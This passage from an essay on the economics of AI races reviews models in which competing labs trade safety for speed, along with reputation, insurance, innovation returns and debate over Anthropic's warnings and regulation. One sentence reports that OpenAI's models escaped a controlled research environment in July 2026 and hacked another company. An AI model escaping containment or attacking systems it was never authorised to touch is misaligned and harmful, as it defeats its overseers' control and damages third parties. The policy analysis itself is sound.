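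Some invented numbers show how this can be rational. In this example, a safe victory is worth 10 to the winner, doom is worth −20 to every firm, and the risk of doom is 40 per cent whoever wins. A firm that was certain to win would expect 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20, or −2, so it would rather nobody built AGI. But if a rival is going to build it regardless, the firm expects −8 if it stays out and 3 − 8, or −5, if it enters with an even chance of winning, so it enters. Certain victory would be worth 4 at a risk of 20 per cent and nothing at a risk of one in three. Because each added firm raises the risk, enough firms will push it above one in three.

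UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three researchers work, quotes Dziuda as saying that firms would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not they were in the market, so they "may as well participate" and hope to win. Bueno de Mesquita adds that such firms may support regulation because a rule that binds everyone relieves the pressure to sacrifice safety. On this account, an executive can warn of catastrophe, ask for rules and spend billions on the race without being inconsistent.

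Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. In a market with few firms, it may also make the race safer, because each firm can invest in both speed and safety. In a market beyond the critical size, extra resources add to the risk. Restricting access to chips could therefore reduce the risk in a crowded market but increase it in a concentrated one.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models a two-player race in which the first to deploy AGI gains a decisive advantage, the second gets almost nothing, and a catastrophe hits both equally. Each player faces the same expected loss from catastrophe whether it races or holds back, so that loss does not affect its choice. For the invented firm above, the loss is 8 whether it enters or stays out. If doom cost 200 instead of 20, the firm would expect −80 from staying out and −77 from entering, so it would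 still enter. Tan calls the conditions under which players deploy despite a negative expected value the "suicide region", and finds that a worse catastrophe makes it larger. Tan also argues that smaller disasters would not end the race, because the winner would still take everything.

The cancellation is exact only if a firm's own entry leaves the risk unchanged. Suppose that a catastrophe means a loss of 200 and that entering raises its probability from 40 to 42 per cent. The firm now expects about −81 from entering and −80 from staying out, so it stays out. When the loss from a catastrophe would be very large, a small increase in risk is enough to deter a firm that believes its entry causes the increase. The argument therefore fits a market leader much less well than a company convinced that its rivals will do the same thing at the same speed without it.

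Tan cites a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) in which two players choose whether to cooperate before any race has begun. In this model, mutual restraint is stable if the harm from a misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan replies that the players no longer have that choice once a race is under way. Tan proposes changing the payoffs, either by making the developer liable for harm or by making the winner share the prize.

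### How much faster labs race than they would under a common rule

Unlike these models, Gan (2026) estimates how much time and safety are lost in a race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* follows three labs through what Gan calls the takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate the engineering of machine learning systems and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab devotes 5 per cent of its compute to safety, chooses how much to use for capability research, and serves customers with the rest. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three have at stake.

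The result depends on how much a month of delay is worth. In the baseline, going slower adds enough safety knowledge to outweigh the longer exposure to risk. Gan measures this benefit as the fall in cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly hazards over the whole period. A decision-maker accepts another month of delay if the benefit is greater than the loss from waiting.

The first case is a common rule that sets the same research share for all three labs. The labs arrive together whatever the share is, and one of them still wins the commercial prize. By waiting, the industry loses only interest, at 0.25 per cent a month, so it accepts any month of delay that lowers cumulative hazard by at least that much.

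A lab that decides alone also loses 0.25 per cent by waiting. But a catastrophe there would destroy three stakes, and the lab cares only about its own, so it counts only a third of the harm. It therefore accepts a month of delay only if the delay does three times as much good, 0.75 per cent. Gan calls this the hazard externality.

The lab also wants the prize, and each month of delay lowers its odds of winning. In the baseline that costs it another 2.5 per cent of its expected payoff. Because the lab still counts only a third of the harm, this cost triples as well, to 7.5 per cent. The full condition for accepting a month of delay is

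$$V \ge Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi$$

where *V* is the value of a month, *N* the number of labs, *r* the interest rate, κ the strength of the contest (how much a head start improves a lab's odds) and π the prize's share of everything the labs have at stake. With three labs, the right-hand side is 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 per cent a month. That is 33 times what the industry would require under a common rule.

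| Arrangement | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Labs race for the prize but count all the harm they add | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Labs choose separately but speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule binds all three labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
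| A common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Two forces raise the risk, the contest between the labs and each lab's disregard for part of the harm it adds. The share of the danger that comes from the contest depends on which force is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75 to 12 per cent, which closes 91 per cent of the gap between the race and the common rule. If the labs first start to count all the harm they add, the risk falls to 33 per cent, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 39 per cent of the gap. The average of the two shares is 65 per cent. They differ because the forces multiply each other's effects. A lab that ignores two thirds of the harm gives three times as much relative weight to any private advantage, and the prize is the largest advantage it has.

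These figures describe a scenario and are not estimates for real labs. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which offered them as judgements. When Gan lowers the risk at full speed to 25 per cent, the contest accounts for 69 per cent of the gap if it is removed first and 20 per cent if it is removed second, an average of 44 per cent. On that average, the hazard externality matters more than the prize.

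Gan did not measure the strength of the contest, κ, either. Gan assumed that racing labs put half their compute into capability research, then looked for the value of κ that would make them choose to. At that value, a year's head start over a rival multiplies a lab's odds of winning by 2.5. The exercise therefore shows how much the prize would have to matter to rational labs that raced at that speed. It cannot show that competition makes labs race that fast, because Gan assumed the speed. If the contest were half as decisive, the labs would put 8 per cent of their compute into capability research and the risk would be 49 per cent.

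The common rule is nearer to a halt than to a slowdown, because a research share of 0.06 per cent is about one chip in 1,700, although the industry's stock of chips doubles every six months in the model. A rule that allowed only a year's delay would still leave a 47 per cent risk. The common rule also maximizes the labs' joint profits, without counting customers or the people outside the industry whom a catastrophe would harm.

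More safety spending helps less while the race goes on. If every lab had to spend 25 per cent of its compute on safety, racing labs would respond by putting all the rest into capability research, offsetting some of the benefit. Their risk would fall from 75 to 53.6 per cent, whereas the same safety spending under a common rule would reduce it to 4.1 per cent.

Adding labs makes the race more dangerous in Gan's model too, although each new lab brings its own compute. The risk is 53 per cent with two labs, 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four or five. Complete openness would make the race less dangerous, because if every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead and each would choose the coordinated pace. Gan concedes that real publication is late and incomplete, and that it reaches foreign competitors. Gan also concludes that one lab's restraint achieves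 much less than a common rule, and that the safety accord six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 would not slow the race.

### Races in which firms copy the winners

All the models so far assume that firms calculate well. Alchian's selection argument does not, and researchers have applied the same idea to AI races using evolutionary game theory, in which players imitate whoever is doing better. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models teams competing over many rounds. Precautions reduce a safe team's payoff in each round. Unsafe teams skip them and move faster, but may suffer a setback that wipes out all they have earned. Some teams are always safe, some are never safe, and others start out safe and then copy their opponent's previous move.

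In a short race where the final prize dwarfs everything earned along the way, whether teams behave safely depends on the probability of a setback. If unsafe teams move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, all teams would be better off being safe when that probability is above 33 per cent, but safe behaviour spreads only when it is above 78 per cent. This is because a safe team wins half a prize against another safe team and nothing against an unsafe one, while an unsafe team wins a whole prize against a safe team and half a prize against another unsafe one. Across both kinds of opponent, the unsafe team therefore wins three times as much before setbacks. Between 33 and 78 per cent, imitation leads the teams to a state that is worse for all of them. Skimping on safety spreads in the basic model even though the setback falls only on the unsafe team.

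Below 33 per cent, the teams do better by being unsafe, and Han and colleagues warn that regulation would reduce welfare in this range. They measure welfare by the competing teams' average payoff, which leaves out harm to bystanders. In long races, where earnings from each round matter more than a distant prize, safe strategies usually win. A reduced version of the model in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has a similar pattern. Constant recklessness does best when the private risk is low, and teams that start out safe and respond to their rivals take over when it is high.

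### Where the results stop holding

These models all assume a trade-off between safety and speed. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the danger fades if skimping on safety gains a team very little. Two teams that know nothing about their capabilities choose complete safety once μ is at least twice their enmity. The danger would also fade if safety work improved the product, since a firm would then have no reason to skip it.

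Gan's result also assumes that delay teaches people how to be safe. If safety research produced no useful knowledge, going slower would only lengthen the exposure to risk, and even a common rule would not slow the labs down. Firms might also hold back for selfish reasons. In *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), they may wait too long because they can learn from rivals who go first.

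The models' results also depend more on the prize going mainly to the winner than on its size. In Polborn's model, a tiny prize is enough to cause extreme recklessness if a small edge decides who gets it, while a huge prize does no harm if strength has no effect on who wins. In Han's short race, the range of setback probabilities in which imitation leads teams to the worse choice is widest when skipping safety makes a team only slightly faster, because the whole prize goes to whoever is ahead by any margin. If the second-placed firm also earned well, such a small lead would be worth little, and most of the pressure to skip safety would disappear.

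In several of the models, firms choose once and never revise their choice. Armstrong's teams pick one safety level, and Gan's labs pick one research share for the whole period. Firms that watch each other and adjust may be able to do better. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), by Fudenberg and Koh, two firms that are level with each other sometimes both pause.

Customers are almost entirely missing from these models. The labs in Gan's model serve customers, but nothing they earn from this affects their choices, and the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model have no income until somebody builds the final machine. A company in such a race cannot lose sales because its product hurt someone, or win a contract because buyers trust it. Han's model is a partial exception, since its teams earn something in every round and forfeit it if they are caught being unsafe. Safe teams prevail when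 those earnings outweigh the final prize.

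## The case that competition rewards care and useful risk

Defenders of competition start from the fact that most companies sell products long before any race is over, and their customers can leave. Buyers, employees and insurers stand to lose by dealing with a dangerous firm, so a firm that skimps on safety should sell less and pay more for staff and insurance. Many of the same people add that markets produce too little risk-taking, because those who gamble on a new idea keep only a small part of the benefit when it works. If both arguments are right, competition restrains harmful risks, but too few people take useful ones.

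### When a reputation is worth more than a shortcut

In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, the economists Klein and Leffler (1981) asked when a firm would keep its promises about quality if no court could force it to. In their model, customers can't judge a product before they buy it, but afterwards they tell one another everything. A firm that sells poor goods at the price of good ones makes an extra profit once and then loses those customers forever. It keeps quality up only if the future profit it would lose is worth more than what it would save by cheating.

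Suppose a firm can save 50 by skimping once, while honest trading earns it a margin of 8 a year. At 10 per cent interest, next year's 8 is worth about 7.3 today, the following year's about 6.6, and so on. For a firm that expects to trade indefinitely, with yearly margin *m*, interest rate *r* and a one-off saving *S*, the condition for keeping quality up is

$$\frac{m}{r} > S$$

The left-hand side is 80 here, more than 50, so the firm stays honest. If it expects its market to last only three more years, the remaining margins are worth about 20 and it skimps. On these figures, a firm must expect at least eleven more years of business for honesty to be more profitable than skimping.

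An uncertain future has a similar effect. Suppose the firm has a 10 per cent chance each year of losing its market whatever it does, perhaps because a rival overtakes it or a rival's accident discredits the whole industry. Its reputation is then worth 36, so it skimps. It also skimps if customers have only a 50 per cent chance of finding out, since the expected loss falls from 80 to 40.

Klein and Leffler's main result is that customers who want quality must pay a premium for it. If rivals push the price down until it only just covers the cost of good quality, a firm earns no margin by being honest, so it has nothing to lose and always cheats. Adam Smith had noticed that goldsmiths earn more than equally skilled workers because customers trust them with precious metals. More competition therefore doesn't always mean more care. It gives customers somewhere else to go, but if it also cuts the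 margin in the example from 8 to 4, the firm's reputation is worth only 40 and the firm skimps.

*Quality-Ensuring Profits*, a paper that builds on this model, describes three situations in which a firm may keep quality up even without repeat business: some buyers can judge quality, all buyers notice flaws some of the time, or the law imposes a penalty too small to deter fraud by itself.

These mechanisms should work quite well for faults that users of an AI model notice and can trace to its maker, such as invented facts or deleted files. They work much less well for a disaster that has never happened, because customers have no earlier failure to learn from.

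### Insurers, staff and the "race to the top"

An insurer can punish carelessness before anything goes wrong. If it charges a careless factory 10 a year and a careful one 4, the owner saves 6 a year by being careful, so insurance encourages prevention as well as covering losses. But the insurer must be able to tell the two factories apart. It usually learns how to do so from past claims, and nobody has a record of claims for AI catastrophes.

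Employees are better placed, because they can see how a lab works. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, explains what the company means by a race to the top largely in terms of employees. Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, and people who care about it choose to work there. Amodei asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was why they chose Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in it. Customers and the media sometimes apply the same pressure. Anthropic also publishes safety methods that its rivals can copy.

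Amodei admits a "real tension" in this strategy. A leading company has more influence over its rivals, but being ahead "also accelerates the field". He also accepts that commercial competition drives a real race to the bottom, and says that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He thinks its record supports the strategy overall. That judgement depends on how much sooner dangerous capabilities arrive because Anthropic competes, which is far harder to observe than whether a rival has copied a policy. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts rather than argues that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

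Some safety practices have spread among the labs. In September 2023, Anthropic published a policy that required stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Anthropic has since changed its policy. Governments were also asking for such policies at the time, so it is hard to say how much the labs' competition for staff contributed.

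A more recent example is the embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside a lab with much the same access as an employee. Anthropic committed to this in September 2026 without waiting for its rivals, and has begun working with such evaluators. Amodei notes that the White House accord has since advocated similar steps across the industry. Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, reported that leaders of other large AI companies had quickly backed Amodei's wider call to slow down. It is easier to make such statements than to let outsiders watch the work, so they are weaker evidence than a second lab with embedded evaluators would be.

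The evidence that customers pay for safety is thinner. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic set out to show that a company can build carefully and still succeed commercially. It has succeeded commercially. Karpf (2026), a critic of industry self-regulation, describes Anthropic in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* as winning the race, with two profitable quarters in a row and a stock market listing on the way. This counts against the idea that a company that talks seriously about safety must fall behind. But it doesn't show that customers chose Anthropic for its safety, since they may just have liked its models. A better test would compare what customers pay for two equally capable models when one is known to be safer.

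Safety could also benefit a company commercially if it attracts talented researchers who then build better products. But success may weaken this effect. *Two Anthropics*, a critical commentary, argues that Anthropic's claim to push rivals toward higher safety standards now conflicts with what the company has become. Anthropic raised $124 million in its first large funding round in 2021, and by February 2026 it was valued at $380 billion.

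### When firms rush and when they wait

Competition can also slow firms down, because each would like its rivals to discover the dangers first. Choi and colleagues model two firms that must each decide whether to release a possibly unsafe AI product now or later. A firm that releases now finds out immediately whether its product does harm, and withdraws it if so. A firm that waits can watch what happens to its rival and run tests, which may miss a flaw but never raise a false alarm. If the first firm's product is safe, that firm keeps more than half the market after the second arrives.

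The table applies their formulas to two invented cases. The whole market is worth 100 in each of two periods, and an unsafe product costs a firm 100 if it serves the whole market or 50 if it serves half. Both products have the same flaws, so they are either both safe or both unsafe.

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the products are unsafe | 55% | 60% |
| Chance that a test catches a flaw | 100% | 75% |
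| Share of the market that a first mover keeps | 80% | 60% |
| Expected profit of each firm if both wait | 22.5 | 6.9 |
| Expected profit of each firm if both release now | 17.5 | 10 |
| Expected profit of a firm that releases alone | 26 | 4 |
| Expected profit of a firm that waits while its rival releases | 9 | 16 |

In case A, the firms together would do best if both waited. But a firm earns 26 by releasing and 22.5 by waiting if its rival waits, and 17.5 by releasing and 9 by waiting if its rival releases. Both therefore release too early. In case B, each firm does better by waiting, whatever its rival does, although both would earn more if both released.

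Whether firms wait depends heavily on the size of the first mover's advantage. If the first mover in case A kept only 60 per cent of the market, both firms would wait. At 65 per cent there are two equilibria, one in which both wait and one in which both release because each expects the other to. Choi and colleagues call the second a race driven by the fear of missing out.

Similar technology also encourages firms to rush. If one product turns out to be safe, the other probably will too, so the firms can expect to share the market later, which makes an early foothold worth more. A higher risk favours waiting, and if the risk is high enough, no firm releases early and competition makes no difference. Less reliable tests make an early release more useful to the two firms together, because it reveals flaws that the tests would miss. But when the products share their flaws, each firm may still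 wait, hoping to learn from its rival's release, as in case B.

The kind of waiting in case B reduces the firms' profits but may be good for everyone else. Choi and colleagues find that if an accident would do enormous harm and the two periods count equally, society is best off when neither firm releases early.

The model assumes that a firm can withdraw a harmful product before it does more damage. If a release caused an irreversible catastrophe, the second firm could not benefit from the lesson. The model also leaves out spending on safety, so its results concern when firms release their products, not how much they do to make them safe.

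### How little inventors keep

Choi and colleagues also find that, in their model of a single firm, the firm's timing is best for society when it bears the same share of the harm as it receives of the benefit. A company that keeps half the value it creates should pay for half the damage it does. This supports the case for more risk-taking, because inventors seem to keep very little of the value they create.

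In 2004 the Yale economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators since the Second World War had captured about 2.2 per cent of the net value of their innovations to society. Don Boudreaux, an economist who defends free markets, found the figure astounding and wrote in Cafe Hayek's *What a Bargain!* (2004) that society pays "a paltry $2.20 for every $100 worth of welfare" it gets from innovation. Nordhaus's revised study, *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005), again found that innovators keep only a tiny fraction of the value, and added estimates for major industries.

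This changes the assessment of the earlier gamble, which earned its owner $100 million if it succeeded and had a 10 per cent chance of causing $2 billion of harm. It was bad for society assuming nobody else benefited. If the owner's $100 million were only 2.2 per cent of the total benefit, the total would be about $4.5 billion. Society would then expect to gain $4.1 billion and lose $200 million, but an owner bearing half the harm would still turn the gamble down.

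We can't judge a particular case from an average for the whole economy, though, since most of the innovations in it, such as a better machine tool, put hardly anyone in danger. Nor does a small reward prove that people take too few risks. Boudreaux notes that Nordhaus suggested excessive optimism as one reason innovators accept so little money, and Marginal Revolution's *The returns from innovation* (2004) adds that the hope of fame partly makes up for the low pay.

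Defenders of speed also count the deaths that delay would cause. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If AI could eventually prevent one death in ten, each year of delay would lead to about 6 million more deaths. Amodei still thinks that building AI too fast is reckless.

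### How much risk growth could justify

The Stanford economist Charles Jones asked in *The A.I. Dilemma* (working paper 2023, journal publication 2024) how large a risk of extinction such benefits could justify. In his first model, each year of using AI raises consumption by 10 per cent and carries a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what they consume in a year. A 1 per cent chance of extinction is therefore as bad as losing about 6 per cent of consumption, so a 10 per cent gain justifies the risk. As people grow richer, they value life more highly relative to consumption, and they should stop using AI when they value a year of life at ten times their annual consumption.

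If the yearly risk of extinction is 1 per cent, how long people should use AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, they should use AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times as rich and accepting a one in three chance of extinction. If the value of extra consumption falls faster, so that wellbeing has a ceiling (a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 2), they should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57 per cent and a total risk of 4 per cent. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, they should not start at all under either assumption.

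Longer lives make much larger risks acceptable. In a second model, people face the whole risk at once and then enjoy 10 per cent growth. With the ceiling on wellbeing, they should accept a risk of up to 4.9 per cent. If AI also halves the death rate, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the limit rises to 29 per cent. Extra years remain valuable because the ceiling only limits how much wealth can improve each year of life.

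Under some of Jones's other assumptions, the limit is above 90 per cent. But all these limits compare having AI now with never having it. Jones points out that it may be best to delay while safety work reduces the risk. If AI would cut the yearly death rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent, as he assumes, waiting a year adds 0.5 percentage points to each person's chance of dying. Counting only deaths among people now alive, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about half a percentage point.

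Jones also describes what a planner who counts everyone's welfare would choose, but competing companies may take far more risk than such a planner would accept. In Gan's main scenario, the three racing labs run a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe.

### Which risks competition selects

Competition may produce the wrong kinds of risk-taking even if society needs more risk-taking overall. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, studied two teams working on the same problem. Society uses only the better result. The team that produces it receives its full value, and the other receives nothing.

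In one of their examples, the first team has a project whose quality is equally likely to be any value between 4 and 5. The second team can choose a project just like it or a riskier one that ranges from 3 to 6. Both options average 4.5 and give the second team an even chance of winning. The riskier project raises the expected quality of the better result from 4.67 to 4.89, so it is worth 0.22 to society. But it is worth 0.28 to the second team, because the first team loses more often when its result is good. If the riskier project cost an extra 0.25, the second team would choose it and society would be slightly worse off.

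Some of the extra risk is useful here, but competition leads firms to take too much. This result holds only if very good outcomes are not too rare. Bhattacharya and Mookherjee (1986), in *Portfolio Choice in Research and Development*, likewise found that the gap between the risks firms choose and those society would choose depends on how lopsided the distribution of outcomes is.

Dasgupta and Maskin conclude that competing teams also choose projects that are too similar. Two unrelated projects that each have an even chance of success have a 75 per cent chance of producing at least one success, while two versions of the same idea may have only a 50 per cent chance. A team that tries something different raises the chance that its rival will succeed when it fails, which benefits society but not the team. Bhattacharya and Mookherjee disagree in part, because in their model neither firms nor society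 care about similarity for its own sake. If Dasgupta and Maskin are right, competition also helps create the similarity that encourages early release in the model by Choi and colleagues.

The worst outcome in this research is an invention that nobody uses, so society can ignore the failures and keep the best result. It can't ignore a catastrophe. If ten labs each have an independent 10 per cent chance of finding a cure, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65 per cent. If each also has an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a global disaster, the chance of at least one is nearly 10 per cent, and careful labs would suffer from it too.

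Dasgupta and Maskin assume that the winner keeps the full value of its result, whereas Nordhaus found that innovators keep about 2 per cent. With that share, the riskier project would be worth only 0.006 to the second team, which would pay no more than that for it even though society would gain 0.22. A small share therefore discourages expensive gambles, such as years of research on an unproven drug, but not gambles that save the firm money, such as releasing a product before its tests are finished.

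## The case that warnings of catastrophe are good business

Another view is that a company can make money by warning the public that its own product might cause a catastrophe. A warning that an AI model could take over computer networks implies that the model is very capable, whereas a warning that a car's brakes might fail implies that the car is bad.

A company that warns of catastrophe could benefit in several ways. Investors and customers may hear the warnings as claims about how powerful its product is. Researchers may want to work on what they take to be the most important problem in the world. Legislators may respond with rules that a large company can easily afford and a small one can't. If the warnings persuade every lab to slow down, each can also spend less on development without falling behind.

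### Criticism that works as advertising

Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, named part of this argument in his 2021 essay *You're Doing It Wrong*, which uses "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts inflated claims about a technology and adds that the results will be terrible. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* repeats an example from Cory Doctorow. Mark Zuckerberg tells investors that Meta, which owns Facebook, is extraordinarily good at making people buy things, an ability Doctorow mocks as a "mind-control ray". Critics who warn that Facebook controls people's minds repeat this sales pitch, and investors may find it more convincing from an opponent. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* applies the idea to fears that AI will launch nuclear weapons or turn everyone into paperclips.

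Vinsel was complaining mainly about critics outside the companies. According to *Start Where the Pain Is*, from Critical Studies of Education & Technology, he returned to the subject in 2024, criticizing academics who deplore the harm technology does but study whatever is newest and most hyped, before it has hurt anyone. Such research may be a poor use of their time, but that doesn't show that companies profit from it.

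The argument also depends on the claims being exaggerated. Kahn (2026) recounts in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* that OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled research environment in July 2026 and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Anyone who warns that AI agents may attack computers nobody told them to attack is now describing something that has happened, so the warning isn't hype, though it may still impress investors.

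### Rules that burden rivals

In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then advising the White House on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means a company turning regulation to its own advantage. Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* that Sacks also mainly blamed Anthropic for a wave of state regulation that he said was hurting startups. Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder whose post had provoked Sacks, called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration on many things, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

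A hypothetical example shows how the strategy could work. If every AI company had to spend $20 million a year on audits, a startup with annual revenue of $50 million would spend 40 per cent of its revenue on them. Anthropic, whose revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August 2026, would spend 0.03 per cent.

Amodei replied that month that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow down frontier labs and help smaller competitors. Many of the rules it has favoured exempt companies whose revenue or spending on training is below a threshold. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, which Anthropic endorsed, applies its heaviest duties only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. With a similar exemption, the startup would pay nothing for audits.

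This is a better reply to Sacks than to Karpf, who argues that Anthropic wants the government to require the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. An exemption for small firms doesn't help another frontier lab that has yet to set up such tests. If Anthropic already spends $20 million on them, the rule would add $20 million to that lab's costs and nothing to Anthropic's. But a company that sincerely believed in its safety practices would also want everyone to adopt them, so Anthropic's support for the rule is consistent with both self-interest and sincere belief.

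A company's position is more revealing when the two explanations predict different things. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, discusses a leaked bill that Anthropic drafted. It was stronger than a proposal called the Frontier Act in some ways and weaker in others, and it would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz was not sure it was better than no bill at all. Overriding state laws would spare startups as well as Anthropic from following many different sets of rules. That fits badly with Sacks's picture of a company trying to burden startups with state regulation, and with the idea that Anthropic always asks for the strictest rules it can get.

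Kahn adds that a rule can favour big firms and still be worth having. Large restaurant chains probably comply with food safety rules more easily than small cafés do, yet San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants and the rules protect diners.

### A call to slow down and a share sale

In September 2026, while Anthropic was preparing its first public share sale, Amodei called for slower growth in AI capability and acknowledged that people had already accused the company of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture for talking about risks. Within days, Karpf wrote that the new proposals all benefited Anthropic and that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. OpenAI did postpone its own sale until 2027, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026), though not necessarily for safety reasons. Anthropic went ahead and listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November,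 according to 虎嗅网's *Anthropic纳斯达克上市* (2026).

Other critics looked at the labs' business problems. Albergotti (2026) suggested in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* that spending billions on a race for the most capable model may make a poor sales pitch. *Frontier Overhangs* (Thompson, 2026) argued that rapid progress has created several problems for the labs, which Thompson calls overhangs, and that slower progress would shrink them. Thompson, who writes about technology strategy, had expected labs to profit from selling a model together with its harness, the software that lets the model use tools and carry out tasks. He has become less sure, partly because Microsoft now uses its own harness, which works with models from several suppliers.

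If customers can easily switch models, a lab has to keep paying for improvements just to avoid losing business. A slowdown that applied to every lab would reduce that cost for all of them, so even a purely selfish lab might ask for one.

Thompson and Karpf both think that Amodei is sincere. Thompson's earlier essay, *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (2026), argued that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to pursue its business interests aggressively. A warning can therefore be profitable even if nobody planned it to be. Alchian's selection argument implies that if warnings attract money, labs run by worried people will grow faster than others, whether or not their founders know why. Going ahead with the share sale doesn't prove that Amodei was pretending, because someone who expects rivals to race anyway also has a reason to raise money. But it does suggest that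 his worry is a limited guide to what the company will give up.

### Warnings from people with less to gain

The warnings are older than the companies. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published their model of an AI race in 2013, two years before OpenAI was founded and eight years before Anthropic was, so they can't have been promoting either company's products.

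Those early worries did help create Anthropic, however. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company's founders told investors they started it "in large part" to help the world gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had long funded research on AI risk, led the company's first large funding round, so fear of AI has raised money at least once, though from someone who already shared that fear.

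Some of the most alarming recent warnings came from staff. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that it and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, then put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10 per cent. The uproar over their posts prompted AI leaders to respond, according to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *美科技领袖呼吁放缓AI开发，全球AI股普跌* (2026). Even if a resignation makes the company's models sound powerful, it is hard to explain as marketing, because the person usually gives up a salary.

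When a company profits from warning of a danger, its warnings are weaker evidence that the danger is real, though the profit doesn't make the danger less likely. Bayes' rule, which tells us how far to change a belief when evidence arrives, shows why. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a danger is real. The company might warn 90 per cent of the time if the danger is real and 80 per cent of the time if it isn't, so its warning should raise the listener's estimate only to 22 per cent. A person with nothing to gain might warn 80 per cent of the time if the danger is real and 10 per cent of the time if it isn't, and that warning should raise the estimate to 67 per cent.

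Several disinterested warnings would raise the estimate further if the speakers had reached their conclusions separately, but many of them didn't. Karpf describes AI safety as a very small world, and people who read the same papers and work with one another can share the same mistakes.

### What warnings have cost

Anthropic told investors that influential politicians had criticized its public positions. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists what the company thinks could follow, including investigations, selective enforcement of rules, and worse treatment in government contracts or in visa decisions for its staff. In September President Trump mockingly called Amodei a "perfect little angel". The company says it will continue its political advocacy anyway.

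Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is weaker evidence that warnings of catastrophe hurt a company. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the dispute began when Anthropic refused to let the government use its models for all lawful purposes, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A company could impose the same limits without mentioning extinction.

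The investor Gavin Baker blames Amodei's warnings for some of the public's dislike of AI. That dislike has fed opposition to new data centres, and Baker fears it is making business difficult for AI companies. Amodei denies that warnings are the main cause. He says the public distrusts AI companies because they have not yet delivered the benefits they promised, and that curing cancer would do more to reduce that distrust than cheerful marketing. Semafor's *Amodei addresses AI backlash* (2026) reports that he also endorsed a central regulator like FINRA, the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves.

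Baker thinks the warnings hurt the industry, while Sacks thinks they help Anthropic. Both could be right. If a warning wins Anthropic $1 billion in sales from rivals but costs each of five labs, including Anthropic, $300 million through delayed data centres, Anthropic gains $700 million and the industry loses $1.5 billion. Rivals bear most of the cost, an externality, so a selfish company would warn more than its industry would like. If the danger is real, the warning may also benefit the public, which neither figure includes.

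### How investors have reacted

Share prices are a rough test of whether warnings of catastrophe are good business. Amodei published his call for a slowdown on Saturday 12 September 2026, and Altman and Musk supported it. When markets opened on Monday, investors sold shares in many companies that supply AI labs. The table combines price changes from Xinhua, 凤凰网 and The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026).

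| Shares | Change on 14 September 2026 |
|---|---|
| SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI | −10% |
| SK Hynix (memory chips) | more than −6% |
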